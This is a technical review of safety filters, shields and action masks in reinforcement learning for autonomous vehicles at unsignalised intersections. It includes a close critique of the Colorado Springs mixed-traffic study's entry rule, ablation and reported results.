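When the filter turns car A's Go into Stop, choosing Go makes the car brake and earns the reward for braking. The training algorithm needs no information about the filter because it treats Go as an action that sometimes makes the car brake.

Their theorem requires a perfect filter, equivalent to the least restrictive supervisor described earlier. The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, and every action it lets through keeps the car in the safe set, the states from which the car can avoid violations forever. The theorem has three parts.

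1. **Safe training.** The car never leaves the safe set, whatever policies the algorithm tries along the way.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one.
3. **No loss of final performance.** A policy that is within *ε* of the best possible return in the filtered process is also within *ε* of the best safe policy in the original process, as long as the filter stays on.

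The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the probabilities, rewards and filter do not change over time.

The argument that shields keep training safe also applies here. Learning converges under the usual conditions, such as trying every action often enough, because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process, so an existing convergence proof still works with the new probabilities and rewards.

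The proof of the third part compares the equations for the best achievable value *V*(*s*) of each state. In the filtered process the policy may choose any action, while in the original process it may choose only safe ones. For a perfect filter, the two maxima are equal:

$$\max_{a}\left[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\right] = \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\right]$$

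On each side, *s′* is the state that follows the action the car carries out. The filter turns every choice into a safe action, so the left side can't be larger. It also leaves safe actions unchanged, so all of them remain available and the left side can't be smaller. The equation has only one solution because the discount factor *γ* is below 1, so the best achievable values are the same in both processes.

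The comparison is with the best policy that is always safe, so a policy that accepts some risk might earn more reward. The convergence guarantee is also weaker for systems like the one in Colorado Springs, because the standard proofs for value learning assume a separate estimate for every state and action. A neural network does not keep these, and it can fail to converge with or without a filter.

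Perfect filters are also hard to compute. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. Three cars on fixed paths already reach that limit, because each needs a position and a speed. The researchers therefore used approximations in their tests on simulated wheeled robots. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety let some violations through, while one that checked each action by simulating a fallback manoeuvre allowed none.

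Alshiekh and colleagues had already made the convergence argument for shields, under two conditions that matter at intersections. If the shield chooses the replacement action, its rule for choosing must stay constant over time. The policy must also observe any internal state of the shield that affects the shield's decisions. A first-come, first-served shield, for example, must store which car arrived first. If car A's observation omits this, choosing Go under the same observation will sometimes take the car across and sometimes make it brake, and the policy cannot learn to predict which.

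### How a rigid rule can exclude the best policy

A simple priority rule usually isn't a perfect filter. Suppose car A must give way to any car coming from its right that is within 50 metres of where their paths cross. The rule never changes and depends only on positions that A can observe, so training under it can still converge.

The rule can fail the first condition for a perfect filter because it ignores cars from the left, on the assumption that they will give way. If one doesn't, the rule lets an unsafe Go through, which makes training less safe.

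The rule also fails the second condition, because it blocks some safe entries. Suppose A is 15 metres from the patch and B, coming from the right, is 40 metres from it, both travelling at 10 metres per second. If A holds its speed, it clears the patch after 2.5 seconds. B cannot get there in less than 3.1 seconds, even if it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Go is therefore safe, but the rule turns it into Stop. If B holds its speed, it clears the patch after 5 seconds. A then takes 3.2 seconds to cross from a standstill, finishing after 8.2 seconds.

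If the reward is −1 for every second until A has crossed, without discounting, the choices are worth the following.

| A's choice | No override | Perfect filter | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | −2.5 | −2.5 | −8.2 |
| Stop | −8.2 | −8.2 | −8.2 |

Training cannot recover the 5.7 seconds lost under the priority rule. The loss does not appear in the training data, because choosing Go never leads to a crossing in this situation. The learning curve can rise smoothly and level off while the policy remains well short of the best safe one. If one approach in ten is like this, the rule delays A by an average of 0.57 seconds per approach.

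Studies sometimes assume that this problem does not arise. *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a study of lane changes, explains good results under a safety supervisor by arguing that the best policy should lie within the supervisor's limits. That is true of a perfect filter but needs checking for any other. Krasowski and colleagues recommend that the set of actions a filter can verify be as close as possible to the set of all safe actions. They warn that if the filter is too cautious, the policy may learn only trivial behaviour, such as standing at the side of the road.

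### How an override could speed up or slow down learning

Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence as an open question, so the theorem doesn't show whether an override makes training more efficient.

An override may speed up learning in several ways. The car has fewer distinct actions to try and no huge penalties to average over. In simulators that end an episode after a crash, episodes also last longer, so the car gets more experience from each. But choosing Go teaches the policy little if the override usually changes it to Stop. Krasowski and colleagues add that an unfiltered policy may learn more about how the surroundings behave, because it also experiences the results of unsafe actions.

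Comparisons can easily favour the override for other reasons. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce earlier results in safe reinforcement learning. They found studies that gave the safe method easier starting positions, tuned only the safe method's settings, or made the ordinary method learn to recover from situations, such as a crash, that should have ended the episode. After they corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

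### What to record after an override

When the policy chooses Go but the override brakes the car, the training algorithm can record the step in different ways. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four, which they call learning tuples. For example, waiting might earn a reward of −1, and the designer might set a penalty of 5 for triggering the override.

| Learning tuple | Stored action and reward | Better suited to |
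|---|---|---|
| Naive | Go, −1 | On-policy learning |
| Adaption penalty | Go, −6 | On-policy or off-policy learning |
| Safe action | Stop, −1 | Off-policy learning |
| Both | Go, −6 and Stop, −1 | Off-policy learning |

Each record also contains the observations before and after the action. With a mask and only two actions, the naive and safe action tuples are identical because the policy itself chooses Stop.

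On-policy methods assume that the stored actions came from the current policy. If the policy chooses Stop only 1% of the time but the override makes the car stop every time, Stop appears in the safe action tuples a hundred times more often than the policy would choose it. The resulting update can be far too large or even point in the wrong direction.

Off-policy methods don't have this problem, and the safe action tuple gives them a correct record of what happened. But if the override always blocks Go in some situation, the value network never receives a record of Go there and has to estimate its value from similar situations. That estimate may be too high, and the error can spread to the estimates for earlier situations. For masks, Krasowski and colleagues avoid this by considering only permitted actions when they calculate the value of the next situation.

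A comparison of the four options on a simulated drone used five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. The adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. The tuples that included the safe action helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement, most clearly for the on-policy algorithm PPO. The ranking may not apply to intersections, because keeping a drone steady is a different task from crossing traffic.

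In theory, a penalty for triggering the override should not change which behaviour is best, because whenever the override would turn Go into Stop, the policy can choose Stop itself and avoid the penalty. The penalty can still steer training towards a worse policy in practice. In one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, only a shielded learner without penalties found the best route. That learner also ranked three actions at a time, and one that proposed a single action without penalties found a worse route, so the penalty was not the only factor.

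With continuous actions, projection can turn many proposed actions into the same executed action. In the earlier example, car A had to brake at 1.25 metres per second squared or more to let B pass. If the policy proposes holding its speed, braking at 0.5 or braking at 1, the projection changes all three to braking at 1.25. The proposals earn the same reward, so the policy cannot learn from the reward that braking at 1 was nearly right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction fixes it, because the policy then receives a smaller penalty for braking at 1 than for holding its speed.

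Markgraf and colleagues also compare making the projection part of the environment, as in the filtered decision process, with making it the final layer of the policy network. In the second version, training calculates how a small change in the proposed action would alter the corrected one. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both versions. But if every nearby proposal leads to the same correction, the calculated change is zero and the policy gets no signal. In their experiments, aliasing therefore did more harm when the projection was inside the policy. With suitable penalties, that version matched or beat the other in a range of tasks.

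### When the policy comes to depend on the override

With the naive tuple, training gives car A no reason to prefer Stop to Go when B is coming, because both lead to braking and earn the same reward. A policy that always chooses Go can therefore be optimal with the filter on, although it would be dangerous without it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training, even if training penalises unsafe choices, since a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them.

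Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this dependence on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The maximum return was 250. They trained some policies without a filter. For others, they filtered actions during training, started episodes only from safe states, and subtracted a penalty from the reward proportional to the square of each correction.

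| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy with the best return under the filter was nearly useless without it. A heavier penalty removed most of this dependence and reduced return only slightly, but all of the policies still broke the safety limits in some tests without the filter. Adding a filter to a policy trained without one reduced its return by about a tenth (first row).

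Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents with different algorithms, overrides and learning tuples, and tested each with the override on and off. They conclude that training with an override always carries a risk of dependence. They also found that on-policy algorithms benefited more from the override than off-policy ones.

Depending on the override is harmless as long as the override works and stays on. The theorem assumes that it does, and a policy may even perform better by relying on it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studied controllers that also choose how long to wait before their next update. Disabling the override and its penalty together made results worse on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone. The paper attributes this partly to the policy's ability to use the hard safety limit during operation, but the test can't separate the override's effect from the penalty's.

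In a car, the override can stop working when a sensor or message fails. A policy that has learned to leave stopping to the override may then choose Go when the car should stop. The only way to find out whether a policy would do this is to test it with the override off, preferably in a simulator.

### Several cars learning at once

The theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes that the environment behaves the same way throughout training. This is no longer true for A if B is also learning. An entry that was safe and well rewarded early in training may later lead to a conflict because B has learned to go sooner.

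Training can still be safe in this case if the filter allows for everything B might do, including things B has not learned yet. The guarantees of convergence and final performance no longer apply. They would apply again if a single policy observed and controlled all the cars, but the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of cars. Ten cars that can each stop or go have 1,024 joint actions.

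Suppose that A and B always arrive together, use the same policy and have no way to tell which should go first. With the rewards from the earlier penalty example (2 points for entering, minus 20 for a conflict), Go has a higher expected reward than waiting only if the other car enters less than 10% of the time. Above that level both cars learn to wait more often, and below it both learn to enter more often. Even if learning settles at 10% instead of swinging back and forth, both cars wait 81% of the time and both enter 1% of the time. Neither car's average reward is then higher than if it always waited.

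A priority rule lets exactly one car enter each time, which earns the cars an average of 1 point each. So a rule can improve the result for cars that are learning together even if it excludes the best policy for one car. The cars could learn the same convention without a rule if they could see which car was on the right, but they wouldn't be guaranteed to learn it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues see a related problem with value networks. These rely on the assumption that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, which may not hold when other drivers are involved. The researchers show that policy gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action using the return of the whole episode, can estimate the direction of improvement correctly without this assumption.

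In their merging demonstration, they also avoided training all the cars at once. They split the cars into two groups, trained one against the other's fixed policy, and then swapped, for ten rounds. This doesn't guarantee a stable pair of policies, since each group may keep adapting to the other's latest behaviour.

Off-policy learning is also harder when many cars learn together, because the old experience it reuses includes other cars driving by policies they no longer follow. For example, car A may learn from a stored record to expect car B to give way, even though B has since stopped doing so.

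## The experiment that removed the mechanism: mixed traffic in Colorado Springs

Theory leaves open whether an override speeds up learning. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the same policy with and without their entry rule in simulations of Colorado Springs. Three different learning algorithms learned to manage the traffic with the rule in place, but none did without it. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it is less clear why training failed, and the experiment did not measure crashes.

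### Rebuilding the traffic

The city supplied turning counts from road sensors at six intersections, and the researchers rebuilt the traffic in the simulator SUMO. They trained on four intersections, numbered I to IV, which have 16 to 21 incoming lanes. They kept the other two, one of which is a three-way junction, for testing. The simulator randomly makes each new vehicle either robot-driven or human-driven, according to the chosen penetration rate. Simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead.

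To check the match with real traffic, Wang and colleagues used the GEH statistic, a standard measure in traffic engineering. For a simulated count *M* and a real count *C* it is

$$\text{GEH} = \sqrt{\frac{2(M-C)^2}{M+C}}$$

If 400 real cars turned left and the simulator produced 440, the GEH is 1.95. Engineers usually accept values below 5, and the averages for the six intersections ran from 1.49 to 2.34. But GEH compares only traffic volumes. It does not measure drivers' boldness in entering a large junction without traffic lights, which largely determines how badly traffic flows when no robot vehicles are present.

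The article's text gives the real demand at intersection I as 700 vehicles per hour, but a table gives 1,157 per hour per lane. The first preprint, *Learning to Control and Coordinate Hybrid Traffic Through Robot Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), lists 694 per lane for the same intersection, so the 700 is probably an older per-lane figure.

This affects one of the study's best-known results, that 5% robot vehicles prevent congestion (an average speed below 1 metre per second) at a demand of 700, while all-human traffic without lights becomes congested at 200. If 200 vehicles an hour were the total for the intersection, one would arrive every 18 seconds, which could hardly cause a jam. If the figure is per lane, the 19 lanes in use would together bring about one vehicle a second.

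### What a robot vehicle observes and earns

Each robot vehicle chooses Stop or Go within 30 metres of the entrance, using the 97 numbers described earlier. The queue lengths among these numbers are estimates. A robot vehicle that has stopped divides its distance from the entrance by 5 metres, the assumed length of a car plus a gap, and broadcasts the result. The estimate omits any human-driven cars behind the last robot vehicle. In a queue of six cars, it omits one car on average when robot vehicles make up half the traffic, and three when they make up a fifth.

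The reward depends on *w*, the average waiting time in the car's own stream, in seconds.

| Decision | Reward |
|---|---|
| Stop | −*w*/200 |
| Go, no conflict | *w*/200 |
| Go, conflict | *w*/200 − 1 |

If Go leads to a conflict with probability *p*, its immediate reward is higher than that of Stop whenever *p* is below *w*/100. After an average wait of 40 seconds, Go has the higher immediate reward even with a 39% chance of conflict. Above 100 seconds, it does even if a conflict is certain. Training also counts later rewards, which a conflict usually lowers, so a trained policy should be more careful than the immediate rewards alone imply. Still, the penalty is weak when the intersection is most congested.

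All the robot vehicles use the same neural network, which the researchers trained on the vehicles' combined experience. Training took about 48 hours on one high-end desktop computer.

### The entry rule, case by case

The rule acts after the policy has chosen. Suppose robot vehicle A is heading east and robot vehicle B north, both going straight.

- **A chooses Stop.** A stops, because the rule never turns Stop into Go.
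- **A chooses Go and nothing conflicts.** A enters if no vehicle on a conflicting stream is inside the intersection and no robot vehicle waiting on a conflicting stream has also chosen Go.
- **A chooses Go while a vehicle on a conflicting stream is inside.** A waits, whether a person or a policy is driving that vehicle.
- **A and B both reach the entrance and choose Go.** The one with the higher priority score enters and the other waits.

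The final article is slightly ambiguous about whether A may enter while a vehicle on a compatible stream, such as a westbound car going straight, is inside the intersection. Wang and colleagues let A enter in the first preprint.

They calculate the priority score "by averaging waiting time and queue length", without specifying how to combine seconds with cars. That choice can change which stream gets priority, for example when A's stream has waited 40 seconds on average and has 6 cars, while B's has waited 25 seconds and has 12 cars in two lanes.

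| Method | A's score | B's score | Enters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the raw numbers | 23 | 18.5 | A |
| Waiting time divided by 200, then averaged | 3.1 | 6.06 | B |
| Waiting time multiplied by queue length | 240 | 300 | B |

The division by 200 comes from the reward, so a programmer might reasonably reuse it here. The first preprint uses multiplication. In general, A goes first if one second of waiting counts for more than 0.4 of a car.

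The scaling matters even more when a car waits alone against a steady queue of 12. With raw numbers, the lone car gets priority once it has waited 11 seconds longer than the average car in the queue. If the waiting time is divided by 200, it has to wait 2,200 seconds longer, which is more than twice the length of a test run. Anyone trying to reproduce the study would first have to determine which scaling to use.

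The rule also blocks some safe entries. A car from a conflicting stream may already have passed the point where its path crosses A's, but A must still wait until that car leaves the intersection. The policy could learn to use this gap, because its observations show which tenth of each path is occupied.

In another example, three robot vehicles going straight all choose Go, one eastbound, one westbound and one northbound. The eastbound and westbound cars could enter together, but the rule, read literally, admits only the car with the highest score.

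This makes the rule stricter than the perfect filter in the theorem of Oh and colleagues, so the theorem's guarantee of no lost performance does not apply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may exclude better policies. In the first preprint, they already planned to relax it to give vehicles more freedom inside the intersection, but they expected that preventing conflicts would still require some built-in knowledge.

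### Training with and without the rule

Wang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system and compares the results. They removed the entry rule and trained with three algorithms for 500 epochs, or rounds of training. Their main algorithm was Rainbow DQN, which combines six improvements to the value learning described earlier. The others were PPO, which is on-policy, and SAC, an off-policy method that also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. All three failed to learn without the rule. With it, Rainbow DQN and PPO reached similar waiting times and SAC did slightly worse.

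The agreement between such different algorithms is good evidence that the failure isn't specific to one of them, but it doesn't measure how much the rule improves training efficiency. If a policy needs 100 epochs with the rule and hasn't learned after 500 without it, the rule makes training at least five times faster. The true factor could be six, or the policy might never learn without the rule.

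According to the researchers, conflicts cause congestion, which "further hinders sampling and training". Early in training, the policy chooses almost at random, so A and B soon enter together. Their emergency brakes prevent a crash, but each may then block the other. More cars arrive behind them and fill the intersection. Once nobody can move, Stop and Go have the same effect, and the policy collects hours of experience that contain no information about how to cross.

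The design of the training probably makes this worse. Rainbow DQN stores its latest 50,000 decisions and learns from samples of them. If 20 robot vehicles are stuck and each records a decision every second, decisions made in the jam fill the entire store in about 42 simulated minutes. PPO keeps no such store and failed too, so overwriting can't be the whole explanation, but PPO also has to learn from data collected at the jammed intersection. The reward adds to the problem because, once the average wait passes 100 seconds, Go gets a higher reward than Stop even if it sends another car into the jam.

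The result may mean that the algorithms cannot learn this kind of coordination without help, or that they could learn it if gridlock did not cut off the supply of useful data. Restarting the simulation whenever the average speed fell below 1 metre per second could help distinguish these explanations. If the policy then learned without the rule, the rule's main contribution to training would be to keep traffic moving, and frequent restarts might serve the same purpose. Another test would be to train in light traffic first and add cars gradually.

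A third possibility is that the observations are ambiguous. As Wang and colleagues define them, the 97 numbers don't include the car's own stream. Two robot vehicles waiting at the same distance on crossing roads would then observe the same thing, and because they share a policy, both would stop or both would go. Only the entry rule could distinguish between them. The software may avoid this by always listing the car's own stream first, and the low conflict rates after training suggest that it does something similar. But a version built exactly as the published description specifies could fail without the rule for this reason alone.

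It is also hard to tell how much of the success with the rule comes from learning. With the rule in place, even a policy that always chose Go would be a usable traffic controller, because the rule would admit the robot vehicle with the highest score and hold the others back. The study compares its method with the city's traffic lights, no lights, an earlier learned controller and an existing method for connected vehicles, but not with the entry rule alone.

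The ablation also changes two things at once, because the rule is either present in both training and testing or absent from both. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues avoided this with their drone by testing each policy with the filter on and off. The same test here would show whether the policy trained with the rule had learned to take turns or only to perform well while the rule enforced turns. If adding the rule to a policy that had failed to learn without it immediately made waiting times normal, most of the improvement would come from the rule's direct control of traffic rather than its effect on training.

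The experiment shows that the rule was necessary in this set-up, with this reward, this traffic and 500 epochs. It does not show that the rule improves training efficiency in general, but the effect is large and fits the earlier argument that a priority rule can help cars that are learning together.

### Waiting times compared with traffic lights

The main results give the reduction in average waiting time compared with the city's own signal programme. Negative numbers mean vehicles waited longer than under that programme.

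| Robot vehicles | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −15.0% | 41.8% | −40.5% | −15.9% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 48.8% | −2.8% | 8.2% |
| 70% | 26.0% | 48.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| 80% | 32.6% | 51.8% | 13.4% | 44.5% |
| 90% | 40.8% | 53.5% | 10.6% | 52.2% |
| 100% | 42.0% | 52.8% | 22.3% | 66.6% |

When robot vehicles make up 60% of traffic, they roughly match the lights at intersections I and III, and from 70% they do better at every intersection. Intersection II is unusual because Wang and colleagues found that only 20% robot vehicles was enough to beat the lights there. The lights at II may be easy to beat. With 100% robot vehicles, the average wait at II was 53% lower than with the lights and 61% lower than with no control at all. These figures imply that switching off the lights at II increased the average wait by only about 22%. The same calculation for intersection I implies that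 switching off the lights made the average wait almost six times as long.

The study counts waiting time only when a vehicle is standing still within 30 metres of the intersection entrance, a distance that holds about six cars per lane. It leaves out time spent further back in a longer queue. This definition does not obviously favour any method, but measuring delay over the whole trip could change the comparison, especially at the busiest intersections.

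The results also changed between versions of the study. For intersection I with 100% robot vehicles, the reduction compared with traffic lights was 69% in the first preprint, 82% in the second and 42% in the final article. Wang and colleagues had changed the reward, the priority score and the listed traffic demand, so these figures don't contradict one another. The size of the benefit therefore seems to depend heavily on the set-up, and the direction of the effect is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

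The trained policy worked reasonably well at intersections it had not been trained on. At the unfamiliar four-way intersection, it was comparable to traffic lights when at least 60% of vehicles were robot vehicles. At the three-way junction, it did better than the lights when that share was at least 40%, and at 90% it cut waiting by about 62.5%. The researchers adapted the policy to the three-way junction by setting the observations for the missing streams to zero, without further training.

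### Blackouts, dropouts and lost messages

In the blackout test, all the traffic lights at intersection I fail after five minutes. With only human drivers, the intersection reaches gridlock within 15 minutes, but no congestion forms when 50% of the vehicles are robot vehicles. Wang and colleagues repeated the test at all four training intersections and found that 50% robot vehicles kept waiting times low and stable.

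This is a good argument for using the method as a backup, but a weaker one for removing working lights, because at three of the four intersections the average wait with 50% robot vehicles was longer than with the lights. The comparison also depends on the simulated human drivers, who may handle a dead signal worse than real drivers, many of whom would take turns.

In another test, some robot vehicles suddenly failed because they lost their connection or their drivers took over, and they then behaved like the other human-driven cars. Wang and colleagues describe traffic as stable even when the share of robot vehicles falls from 90% to 50%. In their more detailed results, however, waiting times at the three intersections other than intersection II stayed under control only if robot vehicles still made up 90% of the traffic.

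At lower rates, the average wait kept rising. The researchers measured its slope, which would be 1 if every vehicle stood still, since each second would add a second to everyone's wait. Without lights or robot vehicles, the slope approached 0.8. With robot vehicles, it levelled off below 0.4 after 2,000 seconds. A slope of 0.4 still adds 24 seconds to the average wait every minute, so calling traffic near that limit "stable" is generous. The robot vehicles delayed the jam considerably, but the traffic may not have settled.

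Lost messages are a different kind of failure, because both the policy and the entry rule rely on communication between vehicles. The researchers simulated errors in the observed traffic conditions by relaying messages through several vehicles and dropping some of them. They report that the method coped with three relays and with a 20% loss rate. If each relay lost 20% of messages, only about half would arrive, so this is a demanding test of how well the policy handles poor estimates of queues and waiting times.

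Losing a message about a *decision* could be more serious. Suppose A and B both choose Go and A has the higher score. If A's message doesn't reach B, B finds no competing decision and enters. A has received B's message, but enters too because its own score is higher. In a reservation system, by contrast, a lost request or confirmation causes only a delay. The same could be true of the Colorado Springs rule if a car had to receive a message from every nearby robot vehicle before entering, but vehicles would then wait longer whenever the connection was poor.

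The same can happen without lost messages if A and B have different estimates of the queues and waiting times. A test of the entry rule therefore needs to drop decisions as well as observations and count how often two conflicting vehicles enter together. Average waiting time is a poor substitute for this count because an occasional double entry that emergency braking resolves quickly would barely change it.

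### Conflicting decisions and crashes

After training, the policy still proposes some conflicting decisions, which the entry rule then changes. These proposals make up about 6% of all decisions when 60% of vehicles are robot vehicles, under 4% at 80%, and under 3% at 100%. In the first preprint, Wang and colleagues took similarly low rates as a sign that vehicles rarely need the rule.

A low rate per decision can still mean frequent conflicts. If ten robot vehicles are in the control zone and each decides once a second, 3% amounts to 18 conflicting decisions a minute. Some of these come from cars that are still approaching, so not all of them would put two cars in the intersection together. But the policy clearly has not learned to manage without a backup. The rates also come from traffic that the rule keeps orderly, so they may not predict what the policy would do without the rule.

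The rule should prevent two robot vehicles with reliable communication from entering the intersection at the same time, but many encounters involve human drivers. When robot vehicles make up 60% of traffic, the first cars in two crossing queues are both robot vehicles 36% of the time. In 48% of cases, one is a robot vehicle and the other has a human driver, who can still enter out of turn. In the remaining 16%, both cars have human drivers.

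The study's evidence on crashes is much weaker, because the robot vehicles' emergency braking was always on. Wang and colleagues explain that the simulator's driving models "ensure collision-free driving", a common assumption in traffic-flow studies, so even the runs without the entry rule should have had few or no collisions. The ablation compared waiting times, so it could not have shown a safety benefit even if there was one.

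The researchers argue that fewer conflicts inside the intersection make the whole system safer. This is plausible, because each conflict avoided is one less time emergency braking has to work. But they write that their policy "is not designed to handle physical collisions" and leave that task to the vehicle's planning and control software. In the second preprint, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting decisions at the entrance may not lead to crashes. How many crashes the rule prevents therefore depends on how often emergency braking fails, which these simulations did not test.

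*Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the approach to a larger network of 14 intersections in Colorado Springs. A later study of that network examines collisions directly.

The final article by Wang and colleagues lists the steps a real vehicle would follow to run the policy, but the list omits the entry rule. This may be an oversight or a simplification, since the researchers present the rule elsewhere as necessary. Anyone who followed the list exactly would deploy the policy without the mechanism used in training, leaving emergency braking to handle every conflicting decision that sent two cars into the intersection together.

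## Other simulation experiments on learning speed

Policies in the Colorado Springs simulation failed completely to learn without a rule, which is unusual. In most other simulations that compare training with and without an override, policies learn either way, and the override makes learning faster or safer. Some robot vehicles have learned to take turns at intersections with no fixed rule, but only after an enormous amount of simulated driving.

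### Early experiments at intersections

Mirzaei and Givargis (2017), in *Fine-grained acceleration control for autonomous intersection management using deep reinforcement learning*, trained one central controller to set the acceleration of every vehicle in a grid of streets. With large penalties for collisions, the controller moved the vehicles too cautiously. They warn that this "might lead to extremely slow learning" and that some collisions happen anyway. They therefore built a safety stop into the simulator, which halts any vehicle that gets too close to another or to the edge of the street, regardless of the controller's command. The stop carries no penalty, but braking and setting off again takes time, so there is still an incentive to keep vehicles apart.

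With the stop in place, the controller could get every vehicle on a large grid to its destination after two epochs of training, and the remaining epochs reduced travel times. On a smaller grid, its total travel time was 36% longer than a conventional optimisation program's, but that program found no solution for the large grid in 68 hours. Mirzaei and Givargis give no learning curve for penalties alone, so the size of the speed-up is unknown.

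Their stop resembles the emergency braking in Colorado Springs, which was not enough for the policies trained without the entry rule. Two differences may explain the contrasting results. A single controller moved all the vehicles, so it did not have to predict what another policy would do. The simulator also pushed colliding vehicles apart, which made it harder for two vehicles to block each other for long.

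In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) used a mask instead of a safety stop. Their car turns at an intersection without signs or lights, and can wait or set off at one of three accelerations. The mask forecasts the positions of all vehicles until the turn is complete, assuming that traffic holds its speed and adding a margin that grows with time. It removes any acceleration for which the forecasts overlap. They trained each network on 20,000 simulated trials, and recorded no collisions while training the one that learned to keep its distance from other cars. After about 7,000 trials, the car rarely passed within 10 metres of another, but it also ran out of time more often.

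Isele and colleagues did not train a car without the mask, so they can't say how much the mask sped up learning. But unlike the Colorado Springs study, they compared trained policies with the mechanism on its own. A policy that chose randomly among the permitted actions kept less distance from traffic than the trained ones. A fixed rule that entered whenever the forecast was clear also did much worse than the trained networks, even with wider margins. In this study, learning therefore added something that the mask did not provide.

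Krasowski and colleagues list six driving studies that used formally verified masks, including one of their own from 2022. Bouton and colleagues also combined formal verification with a learned driving policy in 2019.

Mokhtari and Wagner (2021), in *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, trained agents with and without a mask. Their car turns left through a crowd of pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. The mask predicts the next half second, and if an action would bring the car within half a metre of a pedestrian, it substitutes full braking, which counts as replacement under this report's definitions. A separate network, the state estimator, corrects noisy sensor readings. All the agents trained for 500 episodes and then attempted 200 turns at the same intersection.

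| Additions to the learned policy | Successful turns | Collisions | Out of time | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 6% | 10% | 24.6 s |
| State estimator | 88% | 4% | 8% | 25.3 s |
| Collision check | 88% | 0% | 12% | 30.1 s |
| Both | 92% | 0% | 8% | 28.1 s |

The collision check raised the success rate by 4 percentage points, or eight turns out of 200, which could easily be chance. The fall from 12 collisions to none probably isn't chance, but the check was also on during the test, so it would have prevented collisions even if the policy had learned nothing from it. The check made crossings 23% slower when used alone.

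More importantly for learning, the agent without the check completed most of its turns after the same 500 episodes. It was the only car learning, and the pedestrians walked to random destinations regardless of its actions. A bad decision could end an episode but not cause a traffic jam that disrupted the following hours of training.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues is the broadest comparison of override types. It covers balancing a pendulum upright and the simulated drone from the comparison of learning tuples, with the same algorithms and number of random seeds. Every type of override used the same set of safe states, so the comparison is fairer than one between separate studies.

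Training with an override converged at least as fast as training without one and produced higher rewards at the start. The policies trained without an override still broke the safety limits after converging.

On the drone, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and intervened less often. Projection chose actions on the boundary of the safe set, which often left the drone with fewer safe actions at the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row could leave it with almost none. Small rounding errors also made some projections impossible to compute, so the system needed a backup.

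This ranking is weak evidence for which override to use at an intersection. In the main comparison, replacement picked a random safe action, which added exploration. A car that can only stop or go loses that benefit, because Stop is the only possible replacement for Go. The continuous mask was also a simple new design that required the set of safe actions to be a box centred within the set of all actions, a restriction that a mask over Stop and Go does not have.

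The choice of algorithm also affected learning speed. Among the policies without an override, those using the TD3 algorithm converged much faster than all the others. Researchers who changed both the algorithm and the override in one study could therefore easily credit the wrong one for a change in learning speed.

Some of the studies in their survey are closer to driving. Cheng and colleagues found in 2019 that a projection sped up learning on a car-following task, and Könighofer and colleagues found in 2020 that shields reduced the experience needed. In adaptive cruise control, where a car adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead, Brosowsky and colleagues found in 2021 that masking converged slightly faster than projection. These results make it plausible that an override helps cars learn, but following a car in the same lane doesn't involve working out who goes first, as crossing an intersection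 does.

### Fewer training steps, but slower ones

A filter can reduce the number of training steps but make training take longer. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give enough detail about their drone experiments to check this. They trained each version with PPO and five random seeds. The table compares their full method, which includes correction penalties and safe starting states, with training without a filter. In the first comparison, neither approach penalizes safety violations. The second uses the fastest-learning version of each approach.

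| Comparison | Speed-up to 80% of final return | Reduction in steps to reach a return of 200 | Time per step, with and without filter | Implied computing time to reach 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard versions | 10 times | 2.5 times | 11.6 and 2.3 ms | 2 times longer |
| Fastest versions | 7 times | 1.8 times | 13.5 and 2.7 ms | 2.8 times longer |

The last column follows from the two before it. The filter made each step five times slower, so training took longer overall despite needing fewer steps. For the full method, 80% of the final return was about 170, so most of its advantage came early in training. A figure of "ten times faster" would be correct for that target but misleading for a policy that has to perform well.

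The filter's added computing time matters less when the simulation itself is slow. In a more detailed simulator that included the drone's own software, a step took 16.4 milliseconds with the filter and 14.4 without. If the filter also cut the number of steps 2.5-fold there, training would take less than half as long. Needing fewer steps would be even more valuable on a physical vehicle, where every step takes real time and a crash is expensive.

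The entry rule in Colorado Springs only compares scores and checks which streams are occupied, so it should add little computing time to each step. A filter that computes reachable sets for a dozen vehicles could be much slower. Comparisons of training efficiency at intersections should therefore report computing time as well as the number of episodes.

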